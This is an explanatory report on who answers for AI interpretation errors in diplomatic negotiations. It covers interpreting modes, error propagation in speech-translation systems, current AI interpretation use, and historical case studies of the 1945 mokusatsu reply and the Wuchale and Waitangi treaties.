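# Accountability for AI interpretation errors in high-stakes negotiations and summits

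## How negotiations are interpreted and where AI comes in

Interpreting is rendering speech in another language as it happens, and translation is the same work on written text. When governments negotiate without a common language, each side acts on what it hears from an interpreter, so a mistake can change what one side believes the other has offered or refused. For most of diplomatic history, the interpreter who made the mistake was a person, usually with an employer and a professional code. Software now does some of this work. In AI interpretation, software renders the speech and no human produces the output, which makes it harder to settle who must notice an error, correct it and answer for it.

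### Four modes of interpreting

In consecutive interpreting, the speaker pauses and the interpreter, working from notes, renders what the speaker has just said. The European Commission's *Conference interpreting explained* associates this mode with smaller settings. According to *Toward Machine Interpreting* (Sperber, de Seyssel and colleagues, 2025), a review by Apple researchers of how human interpreters work, a turn may last anywhere from one sentence to more than a quarter of an hour, and a good interpreter tries to finish in about three-quarters of the time the speaker took. Consecutive interpreting is slow but easy to check, because anyone who knows both languages hears the original and then the rendering.

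Simultaneous interpreters speak while the speaker is still talking, normally from a soundproof booth into the listeners' earphones. Most interpreting at the EU institutions is simultaneous. The interpreter typically trails the speaker by two to five seconds. According to Sperber and colleagues, interpreters who follow too closely make errors because they lack context, while those who fall too far behind forget what was said. To keep up, an interpreter may drop a detail or replace a list of items with a general word. Diplomats adopted the method late. Pavel Palazhchenko, who interpreted for the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, recalls in Arms Control Today's *Translating Goals Into Agreements* (2019) that the 1985 meeting of George Shultz and Eduard Shevardnadze was the first formal one between foreign ministers to use it. The Americans proposed it, and the Soviet side hesitated before agreeing.

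Whispered interpreting is simultaneous interpreting without a booth. The interpreter sits or stands beside one listener and, as the European Union describes it, speaks into that person's ear.

Relay interpreting is used when no interpreter in a booth knows the speaker's language. The interpreters then work from a colleague's rendering in a third language, the pivot, according to the Commission's list of terms as reprinted in Traductanet's *CONFERENCE INTERPRETING AT THE EUROPEAN COMMISSION*. For example, if a minister speaks Finnish, one booth might interpret the speech into French, and a Slovak interpreter who knows no Finnish would work from the French. If the French booth makes a mistake, it also reaches the Slovak delegation, and the Slovak interpreter cannot notice it.

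A large summit combines these modes. For the G7 meeting at Kananaskis, Canada, in June 2025, the Canadian government brought in 40 interpreters and 9 coordinators for ten languages. The Translation Bureau's *Behind the scenes at the G7* describes teams of consecutive interpreters who covered the daily plenary session and stood by for unplanned meetings between two leaders, while a dozen interpreters at a separate media centre served nearly 350 journalists. For secrecy, the interpreters saw the schedules and agendas only a day or two ahead.

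### Why each side brings its own interpreter

When two leaders meet, each leader's own interpreter usually conveys that leader's words in the other's language. When an American president meets a Russian leader, for example, the American interpreter puts the president's words into Russian. Harry Obst, who interpreted for seven US presidents, explains why in Government Executive's *The Strange, High-Pressure Work of Presidential Interpreters* (2017). The president's own interpreter has read the president's briefing books, knows the subject, and can quietly ask whether the president meant to say that.

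The other side's interpreter listens to both the original and the interpretation, and does most of the checking. When Obst made a minor slip as a young interpreter, his more experienced counterparts did not react. When he made a serious one, they stared at him with raised eyebrows until he found and corrected it. If he could not find it, he shrugged to ask for help. The correction took seconds, and nobody lost face.

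Delegations can check the interpretation later, in writing. During the arms talks of the early 1980s, Palazhchenko recalls, the Soviet and American delegations exchanged official translations of their formal statements a couple of days after each meeting to make sure they understood the terms the same way. Interpreters' notes may also become the record of the conversation. According to Obst's account to WSHU (2017), President Nixon held meetings with the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev at which only the Soviet interpreter was present, so there is no American record of what the two men said.

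A negotiator who arrives without an interpreter gives up all of this. Steve Witkoff, a US envoy who speaks no Russian, met President Putin three times between February and April 2025 and relied on Kremlin interpreters. Two former American ambassadors, cited in the American Translators Association's *Trump envoy relied on Kremlin interpreter in meetings with Putin*, said Witkoff could not independently verify what he was hearing. The White House replied that he followed all security protocols.

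An interpreter's loyalty matters as much as skill. In Program on Negotiation's *Dear Negotiation Coach*, Sanda Kaufman, a planning professor and experienced negotiation interpreter, describes interpreting for an American businessman whose foreign customers, officials from her native country, would not pay for pig vaccines. The officials discussed in front of her how to evade the debt. She translated every word for the businessman in a flat tone, and he broke off the talks and got help from American officials. Kaufman says she followed the rules, but that doing so was still her choice. She advises negotiators to bring an interpreter who can check the other side's, and to avoid machine translation, which she considered reliably neutral but not yet as good as human interpreters.

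### How a machine interprets

Many AI interpretation systems are cascades, or chains of three programs. In a hypothetical example, a negotiator tells a French-speaking delegation in English, "We can't accept inspections before March."

1. Speech recognition turns the sound into English text. In rapid speech "can't" and "can" are nearly identical, and the program outputs "We can accept inspections before March."
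2. Text translation receives that text and nothing else. Its output is a flawless French version of the wrong sentence: "Nous pouvons accepter des inspections avant mars."
3. Speech synthesis reads the French aloud in a fluent, even voice.

The French delegation has just heard a concession. Only one program failed, but the two that worked properly passed its error on. Engineers call this error propagation. Errors can also arise later, for instance if the translation program turns "before March" into "in March" or the synthetic voice garbles the month.

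Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues measured how speech recognition errors affect translation for Vietnamese and English in *PiDA* (2026). In one example, the recogniser confused *ít* ("little") with *ích* ("useful"), and "little or no effect" came out as "usefully or without effect". Across their test set, translating the recogniser's output instead of a correct transcript lowered the score by between 6.79 and 10.64 points on BLEU, a 100-point scale of overlap with a reference translation. Training the translation program on deliberately misheard text recovered about two points. Missing and added words did the most damage. Foreign terms, which matter in diplomacy, made up more than half of the words that the better recogniser replaced with a wrong one. A listener might ask about "usefully or without effect" because it sounds odd, but an error such as "We can accept inspections before March" is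 more dangerous because it sounds reasonable.

The transcript also loses whatever the speaker's voice conveyed beyond the words. Heavy stress on "March" would hint that the date is the obstacle, while stress on "inspections" would hint that some other form of verification might be acceptable, but the transcript would be the same in both cases. *Hearing to Translate* (Papi, Garcia Gilabert and colleagues, 2025) lists this loss among the known limits of cascades.

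End-to-end models go from the speaker's audio to the translation without a separate transcript. In principle, they keep the tone of voice and avoid errors carried over from transcription. Whether they translate better is still unsettled. *Benchmarking Speech-to-Speech Translation Models* (Koudounas, Futami and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,248 combinations of system and language and found the designs within a few points of each other on translation quality, with far larger gaps in how natural the voice sounded. On medical dialogues, native speakers preferred a three-program cascade 70% of the time, against 17% for the second-placed model, which was end-to-end. These were finished recordings, however, not live speech. Papi and colleagues also judged cascades the most reliable overall, though the newest speech models matched or beat them in some cases. In *The Role of Disfluencies in Speech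 Translation* (2026), which compared translation systems on hesitant speech, cascades led among open-source models, and commercial systems scored highest overall. For Nigerian languages, however, *NaijaS2ST* (2026) reports a consistent advantage for end-to-end and audio models and attributes the weakness of cascades to transcription errors.

The design also affects what an investigator can find out afterwards. If the operator of a cascade keeps the intermediate text, an investigator can compare it with a recording and see which program failed. An end-to-end model may return text alongside the audio, but its translation does not depend on a source transcript, so an investigator cannot trace an error to a particular line.

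A human interpreter who half-hears "can't" can ask the speaker to repeat it or tell the audience that the word was unclear. Neither design yet does this, and Sperber and colleagues found current speech translation systems highly restricted in this respect.

### What accountability means

Accountability is the duty of an identified person or body to explain an error, correct it and bear its consequences. It takes three forms, which often do not occur together.

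Moral accountability falls on someone who could have acted differently. Interpreters accept it when they enter the profession. Laura Burian, a dean and long-time interpreter, refers in Middlebury's *The Ethics of Interpretation* to a canon of ethics that binds all interpreters, and diplomatic interpreters also have legal duties of secrecy. Software has no such duties, so if anyone is morally accountable for its mistakes, it is the people who built it, chose it or relied on it.

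At the organisational level, the body that assigned the interpreter is accountable. In the United States, the State Department's *Assignment of Interpreters to Official Visits and High-Level Meetings* (2004) made a single Office of Language Services responsible for arranging official interpreters. That office now has about 60 employees and more than 1,000 contract linguists, according to a vacancy notice on USAJOBS, the federal recruitment site. Obst says that interpreters who make a major gaffe tend to lose the work quickly.

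Legal accountability exists where a court, regulator or contract can impose a consequence, such as damages. An interpreter may apologise and a ministry may replace them without involving lawyers.

AI interpretation splits the organisational duty between the vendor, which supplies the system, and the deployer, which uses it at a meeting. The vendor can investigate the software but probably did not attend the meeting, and the deployer, who was there, may have no idea why the software produced what it did. Unless the two have agreed beforehand who is responsible for errors, each can reasonably hold the other responsible.

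### What is not an interpreting error

An interpreting error is a rendering that changes the speaker's meaning. For example, the French *nous demandons* means "we ask", so interpreting it as "we demand" is an error.

Negotiators often deliberately choose words that allow two readings, and a faithful rendering keeps both open. An interpreter who settles on one reading has made an error, even if the guess about the speaker's intentions is right. Palazhchenko describes much of the informal talk around negotiations as exploratory, something a delegation can later deny or back out of.

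Governments also disagree about meetings that interpreters rendered accurately. Differing accounts of the first Trump–Putin meeting, in July 2017, circulated within an hour of it. A government's summary is a political document, and its wording can shift even when the interpreter made no mistake. After President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC, in English, what they had agreed about military uses of AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as referring to human involvement in "any military decisions" and, moments later, only in "major" operations, which is a much narrower promise. Establishing an interpreting error requires the original words, from a recording or from someone present who understood both languages.

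### Where AI interpretation is in use in late 2026

Live translation is now a common feature of consumer and office software. Machine Translate's *May 2026 newsletter* (2026) lists it in Apple's phone calls and earphones, Google Translate, Microsoft Teams and Zoom. That month, OpenAI released a model that translates speech from more than 70 languages into 13 while the speaker is still talking. OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) recommends the model for customer support, cross-border sales, education, events and media, but does not list diplomacy.

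Of the settings where AI interpretation is used, conferences are the closest to diplomacy. *ASAE uses live captions & translation in Indianapolis* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the company Wordly provided captions and translation at a US association meeting with more than 5,500 attendees in August 2026. A digital humanities congress with about 800 participants from 59 countries and up to 11 simultaneous sessions used a similar product, according to *AI Beyond the Research Lab* (Alicia, 2026), a post on the product vendor's blog. International organisations have been more cautious, and some have written rules on which meetings may use AI interpretation. At the AI for Good summit in Geneva in July 2026, the vendor Interprefy supplied live captions and transcripts alongside remote simultaneous interpreting into Mandarin and International Sign, and described this as combining AI with professional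 interpreters (Interprefy, 2026).

Human interpreters use the technology as well. One product, Intercall, displays a running transcript and translation to help them catch names and numbers, and more than 3,000 interpreters in 18 countries use it, according to *Built to assist, not replace* (Antonyan, 2026). Others use such tools secretly. The Professional Interpreter's *AI and Fraud in the Booth* (2026) reports that at two recent events, people hired as conference interpreters were reading AI translations aloud from their screens. Colleagues in other booths noticed the long delays and repeated mistakes with names and places. The audience heard a human voice and had no reason to suspect that software was translating, so it could not have known whom to hold to account.

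Ten cases follow, from 1945 to 2026, and each of them faces the same five questions:

1. What did the speaker say, and what did the interpreter, translator or software render?
2. Who could have noticed the difference?
3. Who did notice it?
4. Who answered for it?
5. What check would have caught it?

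## Japan's "mokusatsu" reply to the Potsdam Declaration, 1945

Most historians who have looked into the matter do not believe that a mistranslated word led the United States to drop an atomic bomb on Hiroshima, though textbooks and articles on translation often tell this story. According to the story, Japan's prime minister, Kantaro Suzuki, used the word *mokusatsu* in July 1945 to withhold comment on an Allied demand for surrender, a translator turned it into "ignore", and American leaders took that for a refusal. The case is still useful for working out what it takes to prove that a translation error changed a decision, because the records are unusually good and include Japan's own secret cables.

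### From the ultimatum to the press conference

On 26 July 1945 the leaders of the United States, Britain and China issued the Potsdam Declaration, whose text is in the U.S. State Department's *Proclamation by the Heads of Governments*. They called for the unconditional surrender of Japan's armed forces, said they would "brook no delay", and named "prompt and utter destruction" as the alternative. They gave no assurance about Emperor Hirohito's future. Soviet leader Joseph Stalin did not sign. The Soviet Union was still neutral in the war with Japan, and the Japanese government hoped it would mediate a peace on better terms.

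The declaration reached Tokyo by radio and then, at 4:30 a.m. on 27 July, through Swiss diplomats. *Hiroshima, Mokusatsu and Alleged Mistranslations* (Naimushin, 2021) traces the press coverage that followed. That afternoon Domei, Japan's semi-official news agency, reported that the government would ignore the declaration and fight to the end. The *New York Times* carried this on 28 July and added that Japan had not yet officially responded. Nobody knows whether Domei's first report used the word *mokusatsu*, but the *Asahi Shimbun* and other Japanese newspapers used it on the morning of 28 July, so both the policy and the word were in print before Suzuki spoke.

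The cabinet had not agreed on an answer. The army minister and the chiefs of staff wanted a public rejection. *Japan's Longest Day* (Hando, 1968) describes Foreign Minister Shigenori Togo as the leader of the faction that favoured acceptance, but he wanted to hear from Moscow first. At 10:45 a.m. on 28 July, Togo told Naotake Sato, the ambassador in Moscow, that Japan would decide how to respond after it had received and studied the Soviet reply (Togo, 1945, *The Japanese Minister of Foreign Affairs (Togo) to the Japanese Ambassador*).

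Suzuki met the press at 3 p.m. the same day, for about an hour. When a reporter asked for his view of the declaration, he called it "nothing but a rehash of the Cairo Declaration", the Allies' 1943 statement of their aims against Japan (Suzuki, 1945, *Press Conference Statement by Prime Minister Suzuki*). He said the government saw no important value in it, and there was "no other recourse but to ignore it entirely" (*mokusatsu* is the word translated here as "ignore") and fight resolutely for a successful end to the war.

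### What the word meant, and its English versions

*Mokusatsu* combines the characters for "silence" and "killing". Kenkyusha's, the standard Japanese–English dictionary, defined it in its 1918 and 1931 editions as "take no notice of, ignore" and "treat with silent contempt". A translator consulting the dictionary in July 1945 would have found only these definitions. The editors added a gentler one, "remain in a wise and masterly inactivity", in 1954 and dropped it in 1974.

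At least two people translated the statement separately, one on each side of the war. Saiji Hasegawa produced Domei's English version, while government monitors in the United States picked up Domei's Japanese text from Radio Tokyo on 29 July and made their own translation.

| Who produced or reported the wording | English wording |
|---|---|
| Domei, official English version | "ignore" |
| US monitors, from Domei's Japanese broadcast | "ignore it entirely" |
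| BBC, as Ambassador Sato reported it from Moscow | "ignore" |
| Version that Henry Stimson, US secretary of war, seems to have seen | "unworthy of public notice" |
| Kazuo Kawai, a historian, proposing a correction in 1950 | "withhold comment" |

The wartime versions differ in tone, but in all of them Suzuki dismisses the declaration. None of the translators seems to have hesitated.

There is more doubt about what Suzuki said. The surviving text comes from Domei, whose own translator attended the press conference. He later recalled that when a reporter asked whether the government would accept the declaration, Suzuki answered "No comment". He also said that he should have translated *mokusatsu* as "no comment", but that nobody in Japan knew the expression at the time. Naimushin takes "the expression" to be *mokusatsu* itself and concludes that Japanese politics had no such tradition. The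 translator more likely meant the English phrase, since *mokusatsu* had been in the dictionary for decades and was in that morning's newspapers. His memory is still the best evidence for the popular story, but if he was right about Suzuki's answer, the mistake was made in Domei's Japanese write-up of the press conference, not by American translators.

### How the story of a mistranslation began

Nobody mentioned a mistranslation until 1950, according to Naimushin. That year Kawai, a lecturer at Stanford University, argued that the cabinet had adopted *mokusatsu* as a policy quite different from rejection, and that the Allies had tragically misunderstood it. William Coughlin gave the argument a large audience in *Harper's* in 1953, asking in his title whether this was "the deadliest error of our time".

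American intelligence staff also read the story in *Mokusatsu*, a U.S. Department of Defense essay that, by Naimushin's account, Harry Rosenbluh wrote in 1968 for the technical journal of the National Security Agency (NSA). In Rosenbluh's version, the Japanese government had not reached a decision, so Suzuki gave reporters a politician's standard non-answer. News agencies then reported worldwide that Japan considered the ultimatum "not worthy of comment", and angry American officials decided within ten days to use the bomb.

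The essay contains several mistakes. Rosenbluh lists Stalin among the leaders who issued the declaration. He opens with a dictionary entry from the 1954 edition, which includes the sense the editors added after the war. Even that entry does not give "withhold comment" as a meaning. He also puts the decision to bomb after Suzuki's remark.

Writers still tell the story despite all this, often alongside the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev's "We will bury you" of 1956. In April 2024, *Like a Bridge over Troubled Waters*, in the trade magazine MultiLingual, repeated Rosenbluh's quotations about a "tragic translation" almost word for word, though it asked whether it was fair to blame only the translator.

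### The bombing order came first

Burr (2005), in *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*, a collection of declassified records, documents how the order was drafted and approved. On 22 July General George Marshall, the army chief of staff, asked General Thomas Handy for a draft, which Leslie Groves, who ran the atomic project, wrote. On 25 July Marshall passed on Stimson's approval and Handy signed the directive, one day before the Allies issued the Potsdam Declaration and three days before Suzuki's press conference. It called for the first bomb to be dropped on Hiroshima, Kokura, Niigata or Nagasaki, with further bombs to follow as soon as they were ready. Bad weather delayed the mission until 6 August.

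The date does not quite settle the matter, because President Truman could have withdrawn the order at any time in those twelve days. Historians disagree about how much of a decision he made. Robert Norris calls it a decision not to override existing plans, and Barton Bernstein finds that Truman never questioned the assumption that he would use the bomb. Gar Alperovitz and Martin Sherwin hold that he did choose between diplomacy and force. On any of these views, the popular story depends on whether "withhold comment" would have given Truman a reason to call off the mission.

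### What American officials already knew

American codebreakers had been reading Japan's diplomatic cables for years, under the cover name Magic. On 12 July Togo had written that as long as the Allies insisted on unconditional surrender, Japan had no alternative but to fight on. Later that month Sato urged him to accept defeat on the sole condition that the imperial house survive, and Togo refused.

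The cables also contained the milder answer that, in the popular account, the translation had hidden. The Magic summary of 29 July included a message in which Togo told Sato that "we are adopting a policy of careful study" towards the declaration. Within a day or so of the press conference, American officials who read these summaries had a statement from the foreign minister at least as favourable as "withhold comment". He had made it in a cable he believed to be secret, but the bombing went ahead. It is not certain that Truman saw this summary, although the historian Richard Frank thinks notes from 3 August show that Truman's chief of staff, Admiral William Leahy, was sharing Magic material with him. Frank also points out that Truman's circle did not know what lay behind Japan's peace moves, only that Suzuki had said he would "ignore" the declaration.

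The later cables gave no sign of a settlement. In a cable of 30 July, Sato judged that the United States and Britain would not relax their terms and would tell Japan that it could avoid further bloodshed only by surrendering immediately. On 2 August Togo told him that it was difficult to decide on concrete peace terms "all at once".

The U.S. Department of Defense's *The Uncertain Summer of 1945* cautions that American decisions were not based on intelligence alone. Alperovitz reads the same intercepts as evidence that the emperor would have surrendered if the Allies had been more flexible. If he is right, the obstacle was the demand for unconditional surrender, which Suzuki's translators had no power to change.

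### Whether another rendering would have helped

Even with the proposed correction, Suzuki would still have been refusing the declaration, because he would have said that it was a rehash without important value and that Japan had no choice but to withhold comment and fight resolutely for victory. Richard Rhodes makes the same point in his history of the bomb, writing that whatever Suzuki meant by *mokusatsu*, the rest of the statement leaves hardly any doubt that Japan intended to fight on. The political scientist Chalmers Johnson went further in 1980 and wrote that the word does not imply "no comment" even obliquely. The interpreting scholar Kumiko Torikai believes that Truman would have dropped the bomb with or without *mokusatsu*.

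Naimushin argues that the Allies had left only one acceptable answer, so any reply short of acceptance amounted to rejection. This goes slightly too far, because diplomats do treat "we are considering it" differently from "it is worthless". A formal reply that Japan was considering the terms might have strengthened the position of American officials such as Stimson, who wanted to reassure Japan about the emperor. But Suzuki's government sent no such reply, and a translator could not have supplied one.

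The cabinet's response to Hiroshima also counts against the story. According to Tsuyoshi Hasegawa's *The Atomic Bombs and the Soviet Invasion* (2007), the cabinet met on 7 August and decided only to protest and to send investigators to the city. Togo cabled Sato again that day, asking for the Soviet answer. A government that held to its policy after an atomic attack was probably not close to surrendering nine days before it. Hasegawa thinks the war might have ended sooner, possibly without the bombs, but only if Truman had obtained Stalin's signature on the declaration and promised Japan a constitutional monarchy.

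The Soviet government also treated the ultimatum as refused. When it declared war on 8 August, Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov cited Japan's refusal and said that Japan's request for Soviet mediation had therefore lost all basis. The refusal was largely a pretext, since Stalin had already promised his allies that he would enter the war.

### Who was responsible

Rosenbluh argues that the translator did readers "a horrible disservice" by not adding a note that "mokusatsu" had another meaning. He also criticises supervisors who insist on a single answer, and imagines a Pentagon colonel shouting at a private for offering two. But his "real culprit" is Suzuki, who could have said "We have not reached any decision yet".

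A translator's note would have done little good here, because a careful translator in 1945 would have consulted the dictionary and added that the word might also mean "treat with silent contempt", a worse meaning than the one chosen. The advice to add notes is still sound for any translator who has to choose one of several possible meanings.

Suzuki is a better candidate for blame. He had reasons to be vague, because the army wanted a rejection and Togo wanted time. A dismissive remark to Japanese reporters satisfied the army without formally ending Togo's approach to Moscow. But Domei also broadcast the remark abroad, to listeners who knew nothing of the argument in the cabinet. A speaker who picks a word for its vagueness risks foreign listeners settling on the least welcome meaning. The government's own news agency also chose the English word, so the Japanese government was responsible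 for both the vague remark and its translation.

The Japanese government also had the best chance to notice a mistake. Sato (1945), in *The Japanese Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Sato) to the Japanese Minister*, reported to Tokyo on the afternoon of 28 July that the BBC was quoting the prime minister as saying Japan would "ignore" the declaration, and that the embassy had received no official word of this. If the English wording was wrong, Togo could have corrected it through Switzerland in the nine days before the bombing of Hiroshima. According to Naimushin, nobody raised the matter. Suzuki died in 1948, two years before Kawai made his case, and never had to answer for the word. The only person known to have expressed regret over the translation was Domei's translator.

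Zanettin (2016), in *‘The deadliest error’*, draws a more modest lesson from the episode, that how news media translate a leader's words helps to shape relations between states. The BBC report supports this, since press versions of Suzuki's answer were circulating in Moscow before Japan's embassy there had heard from Tokyo.

### How to tell whether an error mattered

The mokusatsu story fails because its supporters assume two things that each need their own proof: that the translation changed the speaker's meaning, and that a faithful translation would have led someone to decide differently.

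Proving the error takes both the original words and evidence of what they meant to people at the time, so a 1954 dictionary doesn't help with a 1945 statement. Such proof is easy to find for some cases later in this report. For example, both language versions of the Treaty of Wuchale survive, and anyone who reads Amharic and Italian can compare them.

Proving the effect is harder. It requires the date of the decision, to rule out one made before the translation arrived. It also requires some record of what else the decision-maker knew and a plausible account of what that person would have done with a correct translation. The popular story would be much stronger if Truman had suspended the bombing order until Japan replied, then reinstated it after reading the word "ignore".

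Someone must still be accountable for an error that changed no decision, though the consequences should depend on the harm. What Suzuki said remains partly unclear, because the surviving evidence is a news agency's text and one translator's memory of a different answer.

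## Treaties that said different things in two languages: Wuchale and Waitangi

In 1889 Italy and Ethiopia signed the Treaty of Wuchale in Italian and Amharic, and one verb differed between the two versions. The Italian version required the Ethiopian emperor to deal with other governments through Italy, while the Amharic version allowed him to do so if he chose. Both versions survive, whereas the wording of Suzuki's answer to the press has to be worked out from a news agency's report. The two governments never settled the difference, and by 1895 they were at war. Half a century before Wuchale, British officials and Māori chiefs in New Zealand signed the Treaty of Waitangi, which had a similar fault, and a New Zealand tribunal still works on it today. Modern treaty law has a procedure for such cases, but it applies only when there is a signed text.

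### Article 17 of the Treaty of Wuchale

Menelik II, king of the Ethiopian region of Shewa, claimed the imperial throne in the spring of 1889, after Emperor Yohannes IV died in battle. Italy, which held the Red Sea port of Massawa, wanted land and influence. On 2 May, Menelik and the Italian envoy, Count Pietro Antonelli, signed a twenty-article treaty of friendship and trade in Menelik's camp at Wuchale. The treaty gave Italy territory in the north and allowed Menelik to import arms through Massawa.

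Article 17 dealt with Ethiopia's relations with other countries. The historian Sven Rubenson sets out both versions in *The Protectorate Paragraph of the Wichalē Treaty* (1964). In the Italian, the emperor "consents to avail himself" of the Italian government in all his dealings with other powers. The verb, *consente*, is in the plain present tense, with no "if" or "may". In the Amharic, "it shall be possible for him to communicate" with the kings of Europe with Italy's help, and the verb, *yəččalaččäwall*, expresses possibility or permission. Under the Italian version, Ethiopia had given up control of its foreign policy, whereas the Amharic only allowed it to use Italy as an intermediary.

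Translation into a third language can easily obscure the difference. One English text of the *Treaty of Wuchale* has "can use" in Article 17, so a reader who relied on it would not know that the wording was disputed.

In Article 19 the two sides had also certified that the Italian and Amharic versions agreed perfectly and had the same authority. In the shorter Amharic form of this clause, the treaty would be "a faithful witness" once there were identical copies in the two languages.

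### The protectorate, the protest and the war

In October 1889 Italy's prime minister, Francesco Crispi, notified thirteen governments of Article 17. He relied on the General Act of Berlin of 1885, under which the colonial powers told one another of new protectorates on the African coast. A protectorate keeps its own ruler but leaves its foreign relations to another state. Most governments acquiesced, but Russia and the Ottoman Empire objected.

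Menelik did not know that he was supposed to have a protector, and on 14 December 1889 he wrote directly to Queen Victoria, Kaiser Wilhelm II and President Carnot of France. Wilhelm replied in March 1890 that the Italian government would certainly look on Menelik's wishes with sympathy. The replies from Europe revealed Italy's claim to a protectorate. By August 1890, fifteen months after the signing, Menelik had found the discrepancy, and on the 24th he protested to King Umberto of Italy.

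Crispi told Antonelli, who had returned to Menelik's court, that Italy would settle the border only if Menelik explicitly accepted Italian representation. In January 1891 Menelik offered either to keep Article 17 as it stood in Amharic or to repeal it without replacing it, according to a telegram from Antonelli quoted in Rubenson's *Professor Giglio, Antonelli and Article XVII of the Treaty of Wichalē* (1966). Italy accepted neither offer. Menelik denounced the treaty in February 1893, war broke out in 1895, and on 1 March 1896 his army defeated the Italians at Adwa, where about 6,000 men died on the Italian side. In the peace treaty of October 1896 Italy gave up the Treaty of Wuchale and recognised Ethiopia as independent.

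The verb was one of several causes of the war. Italy was also pushing inland from the Red Sea, and the two governments were quarrelling about the border. But Crispi could not have notified anyone of a protectorate based on the Amharic wording, and the governments that accepted his claim had only the Italian version to go by. The mokusatsu story lacks this kind of proof that a faithful text would have changed what people did.

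### Mistake or design

Italian writers long blamed the emperor's interpreter, Yosef, who produced the Amharic version. One argued in 1936, the year Italy completed its conquest of Ethiopia, that Italian good faith was beyond doubt because Yosef had done the translation.

The earlier treaties are evidence against this. In an 1883 treaty, Italy offered to let Menelik send his letters to Europe through its officials on the coast. The Amharic text uses the same verb as Article 17, with "you" in place of "he". The Italian drafts of the early 1880s also left the choice to the king. Yosef therefore reused an old formula in 1889, while the Italian wording changed.

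Rubenson holds Antonelli responsible. Antonelli had worded the Italian draft and knew some Amharic. He later wrote that he had explained every article word for word, and that he and Yosef had entered the corrections in both texts step by step. He meant this as a defence, but a negotiator who worked that way could hardly have missed the article that mattered most to his government. Yosef gave a different account, in which Antonelli dictated the treaty in French. If that is right, Yosef may never have worked from the Italian text. Count Augusto Salimbeni, another Italian envoy, tried to blame Yosef but gave up after hearing his side. He wrote home that such a treaty was easy to make, by putting what Italy wanted in one text and what Menelik wanted in the other.

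Giglio's *Article 17 of the Treaty of Uccialli* (1964) gives a kinder account of Antonelli. On this view, the Italian government wanted only to act as Menelik's "postman", ahead of other nations, and had authorised Antonelli to change the article or drop it. Menelik refused an obligation, the two men agreed on an option, and Yosef recorded the agreement correctly. Antonelli cared more about spoken understandings than written ones and left his own draft unchanged. Crispi then exploited it against Antonelli's advice. Rubenson replied that Antonelli had created the trouble by signing two different texts, "whether he intended to do so or not".

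On either account, the Amharic version records what the negotiators had agreed and the error is in the Italian. Antonelli's state of mind is still uncertain. The best evidence is his own memorandum, which reports that Menelik asked him, probably in early 1890, whether the emperor had to use the Italian government out of friendship or out of obligation. Antonelli answered that it was out of friendship. He may have believed in the spoken agreement, or he may have been keeping the emperor quiet.

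There is less doubt that the government in Rome acted in bad faith. Menelik wrote to Queen Victoria on the day he signed the treaty, and his envoy carried the letter to Europe. The Italian government withheld it until Britain had acknowledged the notification of the protectorate, which it would have had no reason to do if it had honestly misunderstood the treaty.

Hardly anyone answered for the error. Antonelli told the Italian parliament in 1893 that he had passed on Rome's complaint about Menelik's direct letters and that Menelik had apologised in writing, but the published documents contain no such apology. Crispi's government fell because of the defeat at Adwa rather than the error over the verb.

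A second person who worked for Menelik and read both languages could have caught the error by comparing the copies before Menelik sealed them. Instead, Yosef checked his own work. By 1891 Menelik was using Alfred Ilg, a Swiss engineer at his court, for his correspondence with Italy.

### The Treaty of Waitangi

In early February 1840, William Hobson, whom Britain had sent to acquire New Zealand, drafted a treaty in English with his secretary, James Freeman, and James Busby, the British Resident. On the afternoon of 4 February he gave the draft to Henry Williams, a missionary, who had about one night to translate it into Māori with his son Edward, aged 21. The chiefs heard it the next day, and the first of them signed on 6 February.

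Officials then sent nine copies round the country, only one of them in English, according to 1News' *Te Tiriti* (2024). More than 500 chiefs signed the Māori translation, while Te Papa, the national museum, counts 39 who signed the English text.

| Clause | English text | Māori text |
|---|---|---|
| Article 1: what the chiefs gave the Queen | "all the rights and powers of sovereignty" | *te Kawanatanga katoa*, the governance or government |
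| Article 2: what the Queen guaranteed the chiefs | "full exclusive and undisturbed possession" of their lands and other property | *te tino rangatiratanga*, the exercise of chieftainship, over their lands, villages and treasured things |

The translations of the Māori terms come largely from *Māori- and English-language versions*, part of Te Ara, an online encyclopedia of New Zealand. Missionaries coined *kawanatanga* from *kawana*, the English word "governor" in Māori spelling, and a suffix much like "-ship". Most chiefs knew it, if at all, from the Bible. They knew *rangatiratanga* well, which comes from *rangatira*, a chief. A chief who had only the Māori text could reasonably conclude that he would keep his own authority and that the Queen would send a governor. In the English text, he surrendered that authority in Article 1.

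Nobody has settled whether Williams meant to soften the treaty. NZHistory, the New Zealand government's history site, suggests he may have chosen certain words to win Māori agreement, because he believed Māori would be better off under the British. He may also have lacked a word, since the Māori language had no ready equivalent for sovereignty in the British sense. William Colenso, another missionary, feared at the time that the chiefs did not understand what they were signing.

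The exact English text that Williams translated is also uncertain. An English text dated 4 February 1840 was found among a family's papers in 1989, and some people took it for the final draft that Hobson had given him. The historian Don Loveridge concluded that it was a translation of the Māori text back into English. That would explain why it matches the Māori so closely, and would mean that it isn't evidence of what Hobson wrote.

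Since 1975, the Treaty of Waitangi Act has required the Waitangi Tribunal to "decide issues raised by the differences between" the Māori and English texts, according to the Tribunal's *Signing of te Tiriti*. The Tribunal looks for the treaty's principles rather than choosing one text over the other. Waikato Regional Council's *Meaning of the Treaty*, which uses material from the Tribunal, says it considers what the words meant in each culture, the circumstances, comments made at the time and what each side was trying to achieve. Governments have since settled many Māori claims, so the Crown has answered for at least part of what followed from the treaty, though more than a century later.

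Critics of the approach include the ACT New Zealand party, which introduced a bill in November 2024 to define the treaty's principles in law and put them to a referendum. Parliament voted it down in April 2025 by 112 votes to 11.

### Authentic texts, error and correction

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* of 1969, which came into force in 1980, now sets rules for treaties in several languages. These rules depend on authentic texts, the language versions that the parties agree have legal force. Under Article 10, if the parties have no other procedure, their representatives make a text authentic by signing or initialling it.

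When there are two or more such texts, Article 33 gives each equal authority, unless the treaty provides or the parties agree that one of them prevails. Other translations are not authentic unless the parties say so. A reader may presume that the terms mean the same in every authentic text. If they differ and the ordinary methods of interpretation cannot remove the difference, the reader must adopt the meaning that best reconciles the texts in the light of the treaty's object and purpose.

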